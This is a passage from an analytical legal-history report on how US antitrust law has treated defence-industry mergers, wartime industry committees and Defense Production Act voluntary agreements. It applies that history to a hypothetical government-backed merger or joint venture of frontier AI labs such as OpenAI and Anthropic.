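Between the mid-1980s and 1993, the Pentagon's spending on new weapons fell by more than half in real terms. That year the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told the heads of the largest contractors over dinner at the Pentagon that there were too many companies. He expected many to disappear within a few years and said the government would not pay to keep their surplus factories open, but he did not tell the companies which rivals to merge with. Norman Augustine, who ran the contractor Martin Marietta, later called the dinner the Last Supper.

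In July 1993 the Pentagon also confirmed that merging contractors could charge some of their restructuring costs to existing government contracts if the government could expect to save more than it paid. These costs included plant closures, equipment moves and severance pay. Bernie Sanders, then a House member, attacked the policy as "payoffs for layoffs". Congress later tightened the rules so that the expected savings generally had to be at least twice the cost.

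Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the merger the European Commission nearly prohibited. The Pentagon calculated in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. None of these companies had an antitrust exemption, so the Justice Department or the FTC could still sue.

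### How much the Pentagon's view counted

William Kovacic, a law professor who sat on the FTC from 2006 to 2011, thinks the Pentagon's opinion is usually decisive when the agencies review a defence merger. The Pentagon is often the only customer for the product, so it is the most important witness in any trial. Kovacic's *Competition Policy Retrospective* explains that neither agency wants to go to court when the Pentagon will testify for the companies.

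In the Alliant tank ammunition case in 1992, some Army officials favoured the merger, but the Pentagon's leaders let their witness say only that the Army had "no objection" and took no position on the antitrust question. Kovacic suspects that the judge would not have blocked the deal if the Pentagon had clearly supported it. The Pentagon then set up an office to work with the antitrust agencies and give them a single opinion on each merger.

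| Merger | Pentagon's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alliant and Olin, tank ammunition (1992) | No clear position | Court blocked it |
| Raytheon and Hughes, air-to-air missiles (1997) | In favour | Allowed, with terms on missile prices |
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman (1998) | Against | Justice Department sued, companies gave up |
| General Dynamics and Newport News, submarines (2001) | Against | Justice Department sued, companies gave up |
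| Aerojet and Rocketdyne, rocket engines (2013) | In favour | FTC did not sue |

Although the Pentagon encouraged contractors to merge in 1993, it later opposed two mergers. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman were doing what Perry had suggested, but by 1998 far fewer contractors were left. The Justice Department's main concern was that their merger would reduce innovation in defence electronics, according to an official whom Kovacic quotes. General Dynamics and Newport News were the only two builders of nuclear submarines. After the Justice Department sued to block their merger, Northrop Grumman bought Newport News instead, so there were still two submarine builders.

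In the Aerojet case, the FTC concluded that the merger would create a monopoly in certain control systems and raise their price. It did not challenge the deal because the Pentagon wanted it. The pattern may overstate the Pentagon's influence. Since 1992 the Pentagon and the antitrust agencies have talked early in each review, so the Pentagon's final position may partly reflect what the antitrust lawyers told it. Groups inside the Pentagon disagreed about both the 1998 and the 2001 mergers before the department settled on a view.

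### United Launch Alliance

In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), to combine their rocket businesses. They were the only companies that launched medium and heavy satellites for the US government. They were suing each other over their competition for Air Force launch contracts, and agreed to suspend the lawsuit when the deal closed. The companies proposed the venture themselves, after long consultations with the Pentagon and other government customers. ULA would manufacture all their rockets and handle all sales to the government, so within that market it was effectively a full merger.

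FTC staff told the Pentagon that ULA would create a lasting monopoly and would probably violate section 7, unless some public benefit outweighed the harm (Moiseyev 2006, *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*). The companies said they could save the government about $150 million a year. At the time, the Pentagon planned to pay them nearly $550 million a year to maintain their factories and launch sites. The staff doubted that a monopoly would pass on much of the savings.

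In its reply, the Department of Defense (2006) accepted that the savings did not justify the loss of competition, but argued for the merger on grounds of reliability. National policy required two families of rockets, so that one could carry military satellites if a failure grounded the other. Where there was only one family, launches took an average of seven months to resume after a failure. But there were now too few launches to give two separate teams enough practice, and past records showed more failures when launches were rare. A single team could build and launch both families, and could solve problems faster. Boeing had recently needed a Lockheed Martin battery to fix one of its rockets, and contract negotiations had delayed the repair by more than two months.

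The Pentagon distinguished ULA from the submarine merger it had opposed in 2001. That merger would also have combined two experienced workforces, but the Pentagon believed it would not have improved anything as critical as reliability was for rockets.

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to allow ULA in October 2006. One of them, Pamela Jones Harbour, wrote that she was reluctantly giving the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt. The FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2006) still predicted significant harm to competition, and said that the Commission had given the Pentagon's position "a great deal of weight". The settlement did nothing to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed Martin. It dealt with problems that the Pentagon considered separate from the benefits:

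- ULA had to work with all satellite makers on equal terms.
- Boeing and Lockheed Martin had to consider other rocket suppliers fairly when they sold the government a satellite and its launch together.
- All three companies had to protect other firms' confidential information.

The Secretary of Defense would appoint an officer to check that they complied. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) made the terms final the following May.

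Kovacic, who voted for the settlement, denied that the FTC had set aside ordinary antitrust law. He would normally presume that the government should keep at least two suppliers of every weapon system. *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (Kovacic, 2007) argues that anyone who makes a national security claim about a merger should have to show an effect on price, quality or innovation, as with any other claim. Reliability is a form of quality, so on his account ULA passed the usual test.

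### SpaceX and the price of a launch

The most persistent opponent was SpaceX, founded by Elon Musk in 2002. It had not yet launched a rocket successfully when it sued Boeing and Lockheed Martin in October 2005, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise government launches. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2006 because SpaceX had no rocket able to compete for the contracts and so had not yet been injured. An appeals court agreed in 2008. SpaceX also objected to the FTC's settlement and proposed that ULA give up at least part of its subsidies. The FTC (2007) replied that SpaceX's proposals were unlikely to make up for the lost competition.

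The FTC did not expect SpaceX to become a serious competitor soon. Before voting, however, the commissioners got spoken assurances from the Pentagon and NASA that both agencies would do their best to help new suppliers. Kovacic, who took part in the discussions, says that these promises were not in the settlement or any specific written commitment. NASA did the most to fulfil them, with development money in 2006 and a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to supply the International Space Station. The Air Force moved more slowly. SpaceX sued it in 2014 for planning to buy dozens of rockets from ULA without competition, and the Air Force did not approve SpaceX's Falcon 9 for military satellites until May 2015.

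Prices before and after SpaceX's arrival are hard to compare, because missions differ and the government paid ULA partly through annual support payments. In 2014 ULA said its average price was about $225 million per launch, while Musk said it was about $380 million with those payments included. In 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, about 40% less than the Air Force had estimated. ULA then cut the price of its Atlas V rocket by about a third. The savings were smaller on demanding missions. In April 2025 the Space Force planned 28 of these with SpaceX for $5.9 billion, or about $210 million each, and 19 with ULA for $5.4 billion, or about $280 million each.

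ULA proved reliable. Kovacic counts 140 launches without a failure by July 2020, although one rocket in 2007 left its satellites in a lower orbit than planned. He concludes that the FTC made a sound decision, but notes that he is not a neutral observer. Nobody can know how reliable two separate companies would have been. The government also had only one supplier for these launches for almost nine years before SpaceX qualified, and that period might have lasted many more years if NASA had not paid for SpaceX's early work.

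### Why AI labs are different

A White House that wanted to merge frontier labs would probably cite ULA, since a federal agency admitted that the deal would create a monopoly but allowed it for national security reasons. But the argument for ULA depended on the Pentagon buying most of the launches. The Pentagon would pay any higher prices and also benefit from fewer failures, so it could decide for itself whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to let a gain in one market excuse a loss of competition in another.

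The government is a minor customer of the AI labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the Pentagon would have provided only about 1.5% of that revenue even if it had spent the full $200 million in twelve months. Reduced competition would mostly harm businesses and individual subscribers.

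Being the main customer also gave the Pentagon power over its suppliers. In 1993 it could make contractors merge or shrink by ordering less, and it offered to share their costs. It planned to limit the prices of ULA, a monopoly, by inspecting the company's accounts. AI labs, however, can find other buyers and investors if the government stops ordering from them, and no official checks what they charge the public.

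The defence mergers also took place in shrinking markets. Two rocket teams had a reason to combine because each had too few launches to stay in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic lack that reason, since demand for their models is growing.

ULA would be a closer precedent for a venture that built AI systems only for the military. If OpenAI and Google combined their classified work, the Pentagon would again be the main customer, and its opinion could well decide whether regulators allowed the venture. Keeping the venture separate from the rest of the companies' business would be difficult. The FTC was able to tell Boeing and Lockheed Martin not to pass confidential information between their rocket and satellite divisions, but a military AI model may share most of its design with a commercial one, and the same researchers may work on both.

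For a merger of whole companies, RCA is the better comparison. In 1919 radio mainly carried messages between ships and across oceans, and the Navy was one of its most important users. After broadcasting began, Americans bought 100,000 radio sets in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, and civilian sales soon far exceeded military ones. The complaints about the "radio trust" came largely from companies that wanted to make sets and tubes for this new market, and by 1930 the Navy's original reasons for creating RCA mattered little to the Justice Department. Merged AI labs would start with millions of civilian customers.

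## Wartime industry committees and their antitrust protection, 1917 to the 1950s

In both world wars and the Korean War, the government needed rival companies to cooperate more closely than antitrust law normally allowed. Officials put competitors on committees, had them share patents and told each company what to make, but rarely asked them to merge. In 1917 the companies depended on the government's goodwill to avoid antitrust suits. Congress gave them immunity in 1942 and a more tightly controlled immunity in 1950. Most of these arrangements resemble Deal B, the joint venture between labs that stay separate.

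### The First World War

The War Industries Board, set up in July 1917, had almost 60 commodity sections, each responsible for a material or product such as steel, leather or chemicals. A section's staff, many of them businessmen from the same trade, worked out how much the military needed and which companies could supply it. They dealt with a war service committee that the industry chose, usually with help from the US Chamber of Commerce. The committee collected figures from companies, suggested how to share out orders and scarce materials, and relayed the Board's decisions.

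In the first months of the war, committees of businessmen advised the government on purchases from their own companies. This caused a scandal, and in August 1917 Congress limited when people could act for the government in contracts that could benefit them. The war service committees therefore represented only their industries, and the War Industries Board made the decisions.

Besides giving advice, competing companies coordinated their products and prices. To save materials, makers of buggy wheels cut the number of sizes from 232 to 4. Steel companies negotiated maximum prices with the Board as a group. In peacetime, rivals who made such agreements among themselves would have risked a case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and Congress passed no general exemption for the war. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 protected only associations of exporters.

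The companies relied on the administration not to sue. Early in 1918 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to postpone several antitrust cases, including one against U.S. Steel. The department argued that breaking up large companies would force them to raise money that the government needed for the war. U.S. Steel won its case in 1920.

This tolerance ended after the war. In 1919 a new Industrial Board in the Commerce Department tried to negotiate prices with steel producers to steady the economy. Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer concluded that such agreements would be illegal, and the board disbanded within months.

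### The aircraft patent pool

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, Wright-Martin and Curtiss held the most important aircraft patents. Other manufacturers faced lawsuits or high royalties. Congress had set aside $1 million to buy patents, but a government advisory committee persuaded the manufacturers to pool them instead. In July they formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Each member could use the others' aircraft patents and paid a flat fee, at first $200, for every aeroplane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this and Curtiss $40, and the association kept the rest.

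The pool had no statutory exemption. In October 1917 Attorney General Thomas Gregory advised that it did not violate the antitrust laws, but his opinion did not bind his successors. The pool lasted for more than 50 years after the war. In 1972 the Justice Department sued, arguing that members had less reason to compete in research if they had to share the results. A consent decree dissolved the pool in 1975. Labs that pooled their training methods under Deal B would face the same objection.

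### Attorney General Jackson's letter

By 1941 companies had good reason to distrust informal approval. The Supreme Court had upheld the convictions in *Socony-Vacuum* the year before, and Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division, was an unusually active prosecutor. *Time* reported that many manufacturers who tried to cooperate with the defence agencies were afraid of Arnold. It also reported that the new industry committees were modelled on those of the First World War.

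Arnold believed that antitrust cases would help the defence effort. *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency* (Arnold, 1941) called the Sherman Act the government's main tool for removing restraints on production. Arnold's division had found restrictions on the output of aluminium, magnesium, military optical instruments and other war materials.

Many came from international cartels. Hamilton's *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* describes a typical cartel in which an American company kept the US market, a British company kept the British Empire, and a German company kept Germany and South America. Hamilton, who ran the division's national defence section, also quotes a June 1940 complaint from *The Economist* that Britain had let its industrial associations direct war production and that they had failed to produce enough tanks and aircraft.

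On 29 April 1941, Attorney General Robert Jackson wrote to two defence agencies explaining how companies could cooperate without being prosecuted:

1. The agency decided whether an industry needed a committee and who should sit on it. The members had to represent the whole industry.
2. The committee collected information and made recommendations. It could not set policy for the industry or pressure companies to comply.
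3. The agency chose what to do and cleared the general type of action with the Justice Department.
4. The agency sent each company a written request, which the agency's own lawyers had approved.

A company that followed such a request in good faith would not face prosecution. Jackson reserved the right to seek an injunction if the department found a practice contrary to the public interest and the companies continued it after a warning. Like the business review letters that the Antitrust Division issues today, the letter did not stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages.

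Defence agencies used the procedure to restrict the use of tin, reduce car production and have aircraft makers license patents to one another. In October 1941 the department extended it to small manufacturers that wanted to pool their factories and bid for contracts together. Companies formed local pools in Toledo, Chicago and Queens, while makers of household washing machines across the country worked together to convert to war production.

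When the War Production Board took over in 1942, its officials called the committee meetings, chaired them and kept full minutes. An industry group could meet without an official only to prepare information or advice that the Board had requested.

Under rules like these, AI labs could have advised officials on a six-month pause in training. The officials would then have had to decide whether to have one and ask each lab separately to pause. If the labs had agreed among themselves on the length of the pause, Jackson's promise would not have covered them.

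### Postponed cases and section 12 certificates

The War and Navy Departments worried that antitrust cases were distracting companies from production. On 20 March 1942, Arnold, the secretaries of the two departments and Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, agreed on a procedure for postponing such cases, and President Roosevelt approved it the same day. If either secretary wrote that a case would seriously interfere with the war, Biddle would postpone it, though he could appeal to the president. The arrangement did not apply to fraud against the government.

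A postponed case was supposed to resume when it no longer hindered production. *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) explains that Congress suspended the time limits for antitrust violations so that the delay would not let companies escape. A delay could still help a defendant. The government sued 22 large oil companies in 1940, but the suit made no progress during the war, and the Justice Department dropped it in 1951.

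In 1942 Arnold tried to indict Averell Harriman, the politically powerful chairman of the Union Pacific railway, for price-fixing. According to Crane's *Antitrust Enforcement During National Crises* (2008), the administration then quietly forced Arnold out. Crane sees this as part of a pattern in which American wars and financial panics have led to weaker antitrust enforcement and more concentrated industries.

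Companies gained much stronger protection on 11 June 1942, in a law whose main purpose was to bring small businesses into war production. Section 12 of the law, however, covered companies of any size. It let the chairman of the War Production Board certify, after consulting the Attorney General, that particular conduct was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". If companies then acted on the chairman's written request or approval, the government could not prosecute or sue them under the federal antitrust laws, and private parties could not sue them either.

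The Attorney General could not veto a certificate. He had to publish each one in the Federal Register and report to Congress on the system at least every 120 days, but he could withhold the details of the companies' plans. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but whatever the companies had already done under it stayed protected, even after section 12 expired. Congress repealed the section on 25 July 1947 and let outstanding certificates run for another six months, according to the U.S. Code (2011).

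By March 1943 the Board had issued at least 44 certificates. Certificate 44 covered the bureaus through which railways and other carriers jointly proposed their rates, so the system could protect even cooperation on prices. The carriers wanted to keep this protection in peacetime, and in 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to give them a permanent exemption for rate agreements that their regulator approved.

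### Oil and synthetic rubber

In June 1941 Jackson extended his procedure to the oil industry in an exchange of letters with Harold Ickes, the interior secretary. Ickes's 1934 letter had failed to protect the companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, but this time the industry also had the Justice Department's promise. Ickes also ran the wartime oil agency, which became the Petroleum Administration for War in December 1942, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. A national council of oil executives advised the agency, and industry committees worked on production, refining and transport in each of five districts.

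After German submarines began sinking tankers on their way from the Gulf coast to eastern refineries, the agency had to find oil that could travel overland. From January 1942 it recommended how much oil each state should produce every month. In July it turned these recommendations into "certifications", which were production targets unrelated to section 12. State regulators carried them out.

California did not regulate oil production, so an industry committee prepared the monthly plan for dividing output among the state's fields and wells. The oil producers therefore needed federal antitrust protection, unlike the raisin growers in *Parker v. Brown*, who were protected by state law.

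American oil production rose from 3.84 million barrels a day in 1941 to 4.89 million in July 1945. The agency's official history by John Frey and Chandler Ide, reprinted in part in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2025), gives much of the credit to voluntary cooperation. Frey and Ide also admit that Midwestern producers pumped some fields so fast that they would recover less oil from them in the long run.

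Eleven oil companies formed a joint non-profit company, War Emergency Pipelines, to build and run two long pipelines to the east coast. The government paid for the pipelines and owned them. In 1947 it sold them to a new company, Texas Eastern, so none of the eleven kept control of the pipelines.

Before the synthetic rubber programme began, a cartel had contributed to the industry's problems. Standard Oil of New Jersey had agreed with the German chemical company IG Farben to stay largely out of each other's fields, and it controlled important American rights to synthetic rubber. On 25 March 1942, five days after the agreement on postponing cases, Standard settled an antitrust case with the Justice Department. Standard and its co-defendants paid $50,000 in fines, and Standard agreed to license the rubber patents royalty-free during the war.

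By then Japan was cutting off most of America's natural rubber. In December 1941 Standard and the four largest tyre makers had agreed to share patents and technical information under a government agency, the Rubber Reserve Company. The government then paid for dozens of plants and hired chemical, oil and rubber companies to run them, using a common recipe for the main type of rubber. American output of synthetic rubber grew from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 800,000 in 1945.

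This programme combined parts of Deals B and C, because the companies shared their technology and the government owned the factories. The companies kept their existing businesses and went on competing to sell tyres. The government kept most of the factories until 1955, then sold them to several buyers under a law meant to create a competitive industry. A government that had bought several AI labs could likewise sell their assets separately, though research teams would be harder to divide than factories.

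### The original section 708

Many of the president's wartime economic powers had lapsed by the time the Korean War began in June 1950. Congress passed the Defense Production Act that September to replace them, modelling it on two laws from the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). Section 708 of the original act (U.S. Congress, *Defense Production Act of 1950*, 1950) gave companies immunity for carrying out voluntary agreements.

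A company received antitrust protection only if the president or an authorised official had first approved the agreement, then requested specific conduct under it and found that the conduct served the public interest by contributing to national defence. If the president delegated this power, the official normally had to be someone the Senate had confirmed. That official also had to consult the Attorney General and the FTC chairman at least ten days before making a request, and needed the Attorney General's approval to make it.

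| Arrangement | Attorney General's role | Could the federal government sue? | Could private parties sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War committees | No fixed role | Yes | Yes |
| Jackson's letter, 1941 | Cleared the general plan | For an injunction | Yes |
| Postponement, March 1942 | Could appeal to the president | After the delay | Yes |
| Section 12 certificate, June 1942 | Had to be consulted | No | No |
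| Section 708 request, 1950 | Had to approve | No | No |

Abrams, who headed the Antitrust Division section that dealt with these clearances, stressed that nothing short of this procedure gave immunity, and cited *Socony-Vacuum*.

By early 1952 the government had approved six pools of small manufacturers and 18 "integration committees" for military products such as tanks, rockets and trucks. Companies on these committees exchanged technical information, supplies and equipment, and the armed forces made the final decisions. A separate agreement covered the B-47 bomber, which Boeing had designed but Douglas and Lockheed also built. The B-47 agreement is one of the closest precedents for AI labs sharing a model, because rivals had to exchange enough knowledge to make the same advanced product.

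Other agreements were less obviously military. Boston newspapers limited the copies they sent to newsstands to save paper, and banks took advice from a committee on whether a loan would add to inflation. The Antitrust Division recommended that officials seriously consider a regulation or order before using an agreement. An order often protected the companies better and did not require rivals to agree on anything.

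Hundreds of ordinary advisory committees operated outside section 708. In October 1950 the Justice Department told the defence agencies that full-time government officials must call and chair the meetings, set the agenda and make every decision. By March 1951 it had heard of committees that met without an official, let the industry set the agenda or made decisions themselves. In September the department sent the agencies a list of 18 improper practices that a House inquiry had uncovered.

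### The oil committees of 1951 and 1956

In 1951 Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry, and its exports nearly stopped. Under a voluntary agreement, American oil companies with foreign operations formed the Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee to help replace the missing oil. According to a later State Department document, the companies had no other legal way to collaborate effectively in such an emergency.

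The government was investigating the same industry for suspected cartel behavior. According to a Justice Department report in the State Department's files, FTC staff completed a report on the companies' international agreements in October 1951, and the Attorney General then decided that a grand jury should investigate. In April 1953 the Justice Department sued the five largest American companies in the international oil trade.

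The State Department nevertheless wanted those five companies to help restart Iran's oil industry. In 1954, while still defendants in a cartel case, they joined a government-arranged consortium with British, Dutch and French partners to produce and export Iranian oil. Attorney General Herbert Brownell had advised that the plan would not in itself violate the antitrust laws.

Congress narrowed section 708 in 1955. New agreements could cover little more than exchanges of technology, materials and staff for making military equipment. Earlier agreements remained valid, so officials could still use the 1951 oil agreement when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. On 10 August they drew up a plan of action under it that created the Middle East Emergency Committee of 15 oil companies.

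Fighting closed the canal that autumn. The government did not let the committee start work until 30 November, partly to put pressure on Britain and France to withdraw their troops from Egypt. The companies then shared information about supplies and shipping and rearranged tanker routes so that more oil from the Americas reached Europe. Europe got through the winter with only moderate shortages.

American producers also raised their crude oil prices in January 1957, and Congress held hearings on whether they had taken advantage of the emergency. In 1958 a federal grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to raise prices. A judge acquitted them in 1960 because the evidence did not prove an agreement. Membership of the emergency committee had not given them general immunity for their pricing decisions. But the acquittal shows how hard it can be to tell whether rivals who meet legally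 to discuss supply have also coordinated their prices.

### Unpaid executives and large companies

Throughout this period the government borrowed executives from industry. In the world wars people called them dollar-a-year men, because many took a token salary. Section 710 of the 1950 act let the president employ experts without pay and exempt them from several conflict-of-interest laws. Their companies could keep paying them, so a steel executive might draw his company salary while helping to decide how the government treated steel companies.

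In 1955 and 1956 a House subcommittee under Emanuel Celler investigated these appointments. It looked closely at the Business and Defense Services Administration, a Commerce Department agency where unpaid executives ran many of the divisions responsible for their own industries. Celler thought the system gave large companies influence over public decisions and access to information that smaller rivals lacked. The Commerce Department refused to hand over some of the records he wanted.

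Defenders replied that the government needed people who knew what each factory could produce, and that few such people would leave good jobs for a civil service salary. Short appointments also gave the country a reserve of executives with government experience in case of a larger war. In 1955 Congress kept the system of unpaid executives but required agencies to look first for someone they could pay, and made the unpaid executives disclose their business interests.

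Critics also complained that mobilisation favoured large companies. Hamilton reported that 56 corporations held about three-quarters of defence supply contracts by value in 1941, and a later government study found that 100 companies received two-thirds of the main contracts between 1940 and 1944. Large manufacturers could reply that few small businesses were able to build bombers or warships, and that many small businesses worked on these contracts as subcontractors.

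War production could also increase competition, as it did in the aluminium industry. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the Second World War. Afterwards the government sold or leased many of the plants it had funded to Reynolds and Kaiser, which gave Alcoa two serious competitors. During the Korean War the Antitrust Division wanted the government to bring in more producers as it expanded capacity. According to Abrams, the mobilisation agencies had not taken this advice by early 1952, and the Division had no power to make them.

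### Did any of the protection cover a merger?

The government mainly protected joint production, the allocation of orders and materials, and shared technology among companies that stayed separate. None of the section 708 agreements that Abrams lists was a merger.

It is less certain whether any section 12 certificate covered a merger. The 1942 law applied to "any act or thing" that the war required, which was broad enough to include an acquisition. No well-known certificate approved a merger, but ruling one out would require checking the published certificates one by one. When the telegraph companies wanted to merge in 1943, Congress passed a separate law for them even though section 12 was already in force.

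A certificate would have protected a merger for longer than it protected a committee. A committee's continuing work lost its protection when section 12 expired, but an acquisition completed during the war would have been a past act, which the law permanently shielded from federal antitrust suits.

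## Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act still gives rival companies antitrust protection when they cooperate at the federal government's request. Congress rewrote the section in 1975 and amended it in 1991 and 2009, so companies now have to meet more conditions than they did in 1950. Labs that trained a model together for national defence could probably use this protection. A merger would be much harder to fit into the section's terms, although they do not expressly exclude one.

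### How an agreement takes effect

Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must first find that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to preparedness programmes. The president can then let officials whom the Senate has confirmed handle the rest. The official in charge of an agreement, its sponsor, goes through these steps:

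1. At least ten days before approaching companies, the sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC. The Attorney General has to approve the approach.
2. The sponsor issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after public notice and with the Attorney General's approval. The rules must appear at least 30 days before they take effect.
3. The sponsor chairs the meetings at which the companies draft the agreement, and the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The sponsor announces each meeting in the Federal Register a week ahead and sends both agencies a verbatim transcript.
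4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for national defence and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General finds in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose through an agreement with "less anticompetitive effects", or without any agreement. The Attorney General publishes this finding in the Federal Register.

Outsiders may attend the meetings unless the sponsor closes them, for example to protect classified information or trade secrets. The sponsor can withhold the same kinds of material from the public transcripts. Labs could therefore discuss their training methods in private, but the public would know that an agreement existed and how the Attorney General had justified it.

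Participants usually need more detail than a voluntary agreement contains. They can provide it in a plan of action, a documented method for carrying out an existing agreement. If labs agreed to help defend the power grid, a plan could specify which lab would supply which engineers and chips. Each plan needs its own certification and its own finding by the Attorney General.

An agreement lasts for five years, up from two before 2009, and the sponsor and the Attorney General can renew it by repeating their certification and finding. Either can change or end it in writing at any time. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry it out, and the companies must keep records and open them to the sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC. The two antitrust agencies monitor whether the companies follow the terms, and they have a duty to protect competition. The participants must be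 "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it.

In 2009, Congress added a faster procedure for events that damage or destroy critical infrastructure. If the president personally decides that an agreement is necessary to deal with such an event, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and the government can publish the rules and meeting notices later. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid might qualify. The Attorney General would still have to make the finding about less anticompetitive alternatives.

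### What the antitrust defence covers

Companies with an approved agreement can still be sued, but they have a defence, which they must raise and prove in court. It applies to civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws, including section 7, and under "any similar law of any State". In this respect it is broader than the state action doctrine, which leaves state antitrust law in force. The labs could use the defence if Texas sued over a joint project that the Department of War had approved, but not if the European Commission brought a case.

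A company has to prove that the president initiated the agreement, that the company followed the statute, the rules and the agreement's terms, and that the agreement or plan specified the action or covered it. The president or the president's designee must also have "authorized and actively supervised" the arrangement, which resembles the supervision that *Midcal* requires of states. Companies could lose their protection if officials approved a plan and then ignored it.

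The defence also covers what companies do while drafting an agreement, even if the government never approves it, as long as the president initiated the process. Labs that worked out a plan among themselves before the White House asked for one would not be protected.

Before 1991, companies had to show that they had acted in good faith. Congress changed the test, and a plaintiff can now defeat the defence by showing that a company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The defence also doesn't cover anything outside the agreement's scope. If two labs had approval to share chips and used the same meeting to agree on subscription prices, they would have no defence for the price agreement. If the Attorney General ended the agreement, anything the companies did together afterwards would be unprotected.

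Labs with an approved agreement might still have to give premerger notification. The notification statute doesn't cover deals that another federal law specifically exempts from the antitrust laws, but section 708 provides only a defence and states that the rest of the Act gives no antitrust immunity.

A company sued for breach of contract can defend itself by showing that it broke the contract mainly because of something it did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. A lab that moved its chips to a joint defence project could use this defence against business customers whose service it had cut, though it would still have to limit their losses where it could.

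### Ships, medical supplies and munitions

The longest-running agreements concern shipping. Under the Voluntary Tanker Agreement, which goes back to the Korean War, owners promise to make tankers available to the military in an emergency. The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, introduced in 1997, covers cargo ships and the trucks, trains and port equipment that move containers to and from the ships. In peacetime, shipping companies plan with the military how they would share the work in an emergency, and in return they get priority for some of the military's ordinary cargo. They remain separate companies and compete for commercial customers.

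The government used section 708 in 2020 to respond to COVID-19. On 27 March, President Trump gave the secretaries of health and of homeland security his power to make agreements about the disease. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the homeland security department, then drew up an agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies. It allowed the companies to share information about shortages and help FEMA decide where to send masks, gloves and other equipment.

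That agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, almost five months after the delegation. In the meantime, companies relied on weaker protection. In April, the Justice Department sent a business review letter to five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, telling them it did not intend to challenge their work with the government on supplies. Five months is a long time in AI, where a lab may release several models in a year, but officials who already had rules and a draft agreement could move faster.

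FEMA later acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A shortage of qualified officials would be a more serious problem in AI, because the companies' antitrust defence depends on active supervision and the people best able to supervise a large training run mostly work for the labs.

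The most recent presidential finding, made by President Trump on 11 June 2026, was that limited factory capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might prevent the country from producing enough munitions. The determination in the Federal Register (2026) lets the Secretary of War arrange voluntary agreements and plans of action, subject to the usual consultation and to the Attorney General's approval. It names no companies and approves no agreement, so the secretary still had to complete the other steps before any supplier was protected.

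Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the defence industry, had been pushing for voluntary agreements for nine months. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes him as saying that they would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". However, the statute protects only cooperation that the government has approved. An agreement between AI labs would need a separate finding about AI, since the current one covers only munitions, missiles and related equipment.

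### Could an agreement cover a merger?

Section 708 would protect Deal A, the full merger of two labs, only if a court accepted several separate claims about national defence and about what counts as an agreement under the statute.

**AI as national defence.** The Act defines national defence to include military production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". The definition does not mention AI, but a model that the armed forces use or that protects power grids from hackers would easily fit it. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

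Congress has also widened the purposes for which companies may make agreements. In 1969 it dropped a 1955 limit that had confined new agreements to military equipment. In 2009 it removed language that tied agreements to preparedness programmes and extra productive capacity. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries.

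Judges are reluctant to second-guess a president's view of a threat, so this part of the argument would probably succeed for the labs' military and security work. It is weaker for the rest of a merger, because OpenAI and Anthropic would also combine their chatbot subscriptions and their sales to ordinary businesses, and a plaintiff could question whether those relate to defence.

A merger might count as a "voluntary agreement", a term Section 708 does not define. Companies that merge do sign an agreement, and the defence covers "any action taken to develop or carry out" an approved one. The White House could arrange the merger in two stages. Several labs would first agree to speed up military AI, then adopt a plan of action under which OpenAI and Anthropic would combine. Other labs would probably have to join the first stage, because two companies might not be representative of the industry.

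Most of the section, however, assumes that the participants stay separate. They attend meetings, keep minutes and follow terms that officials can change. Once merged, two labs could no longer make agreements with each other. A judge might also hesitate to read the phrase "plan of action" as letting officials approve a merger of companies worth more than a trillion dollars. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad reading when it held that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not authorise tariffs.

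A merger would be permanent even though the agreement behind it is temporary, but the labs could argue that they need protection only on the day they merge. Under *Copperweld*, section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply to the merged company's later decisions. If officials ended the agreement, section 708 would remove protection only from later acts, not from the completed acquisition.

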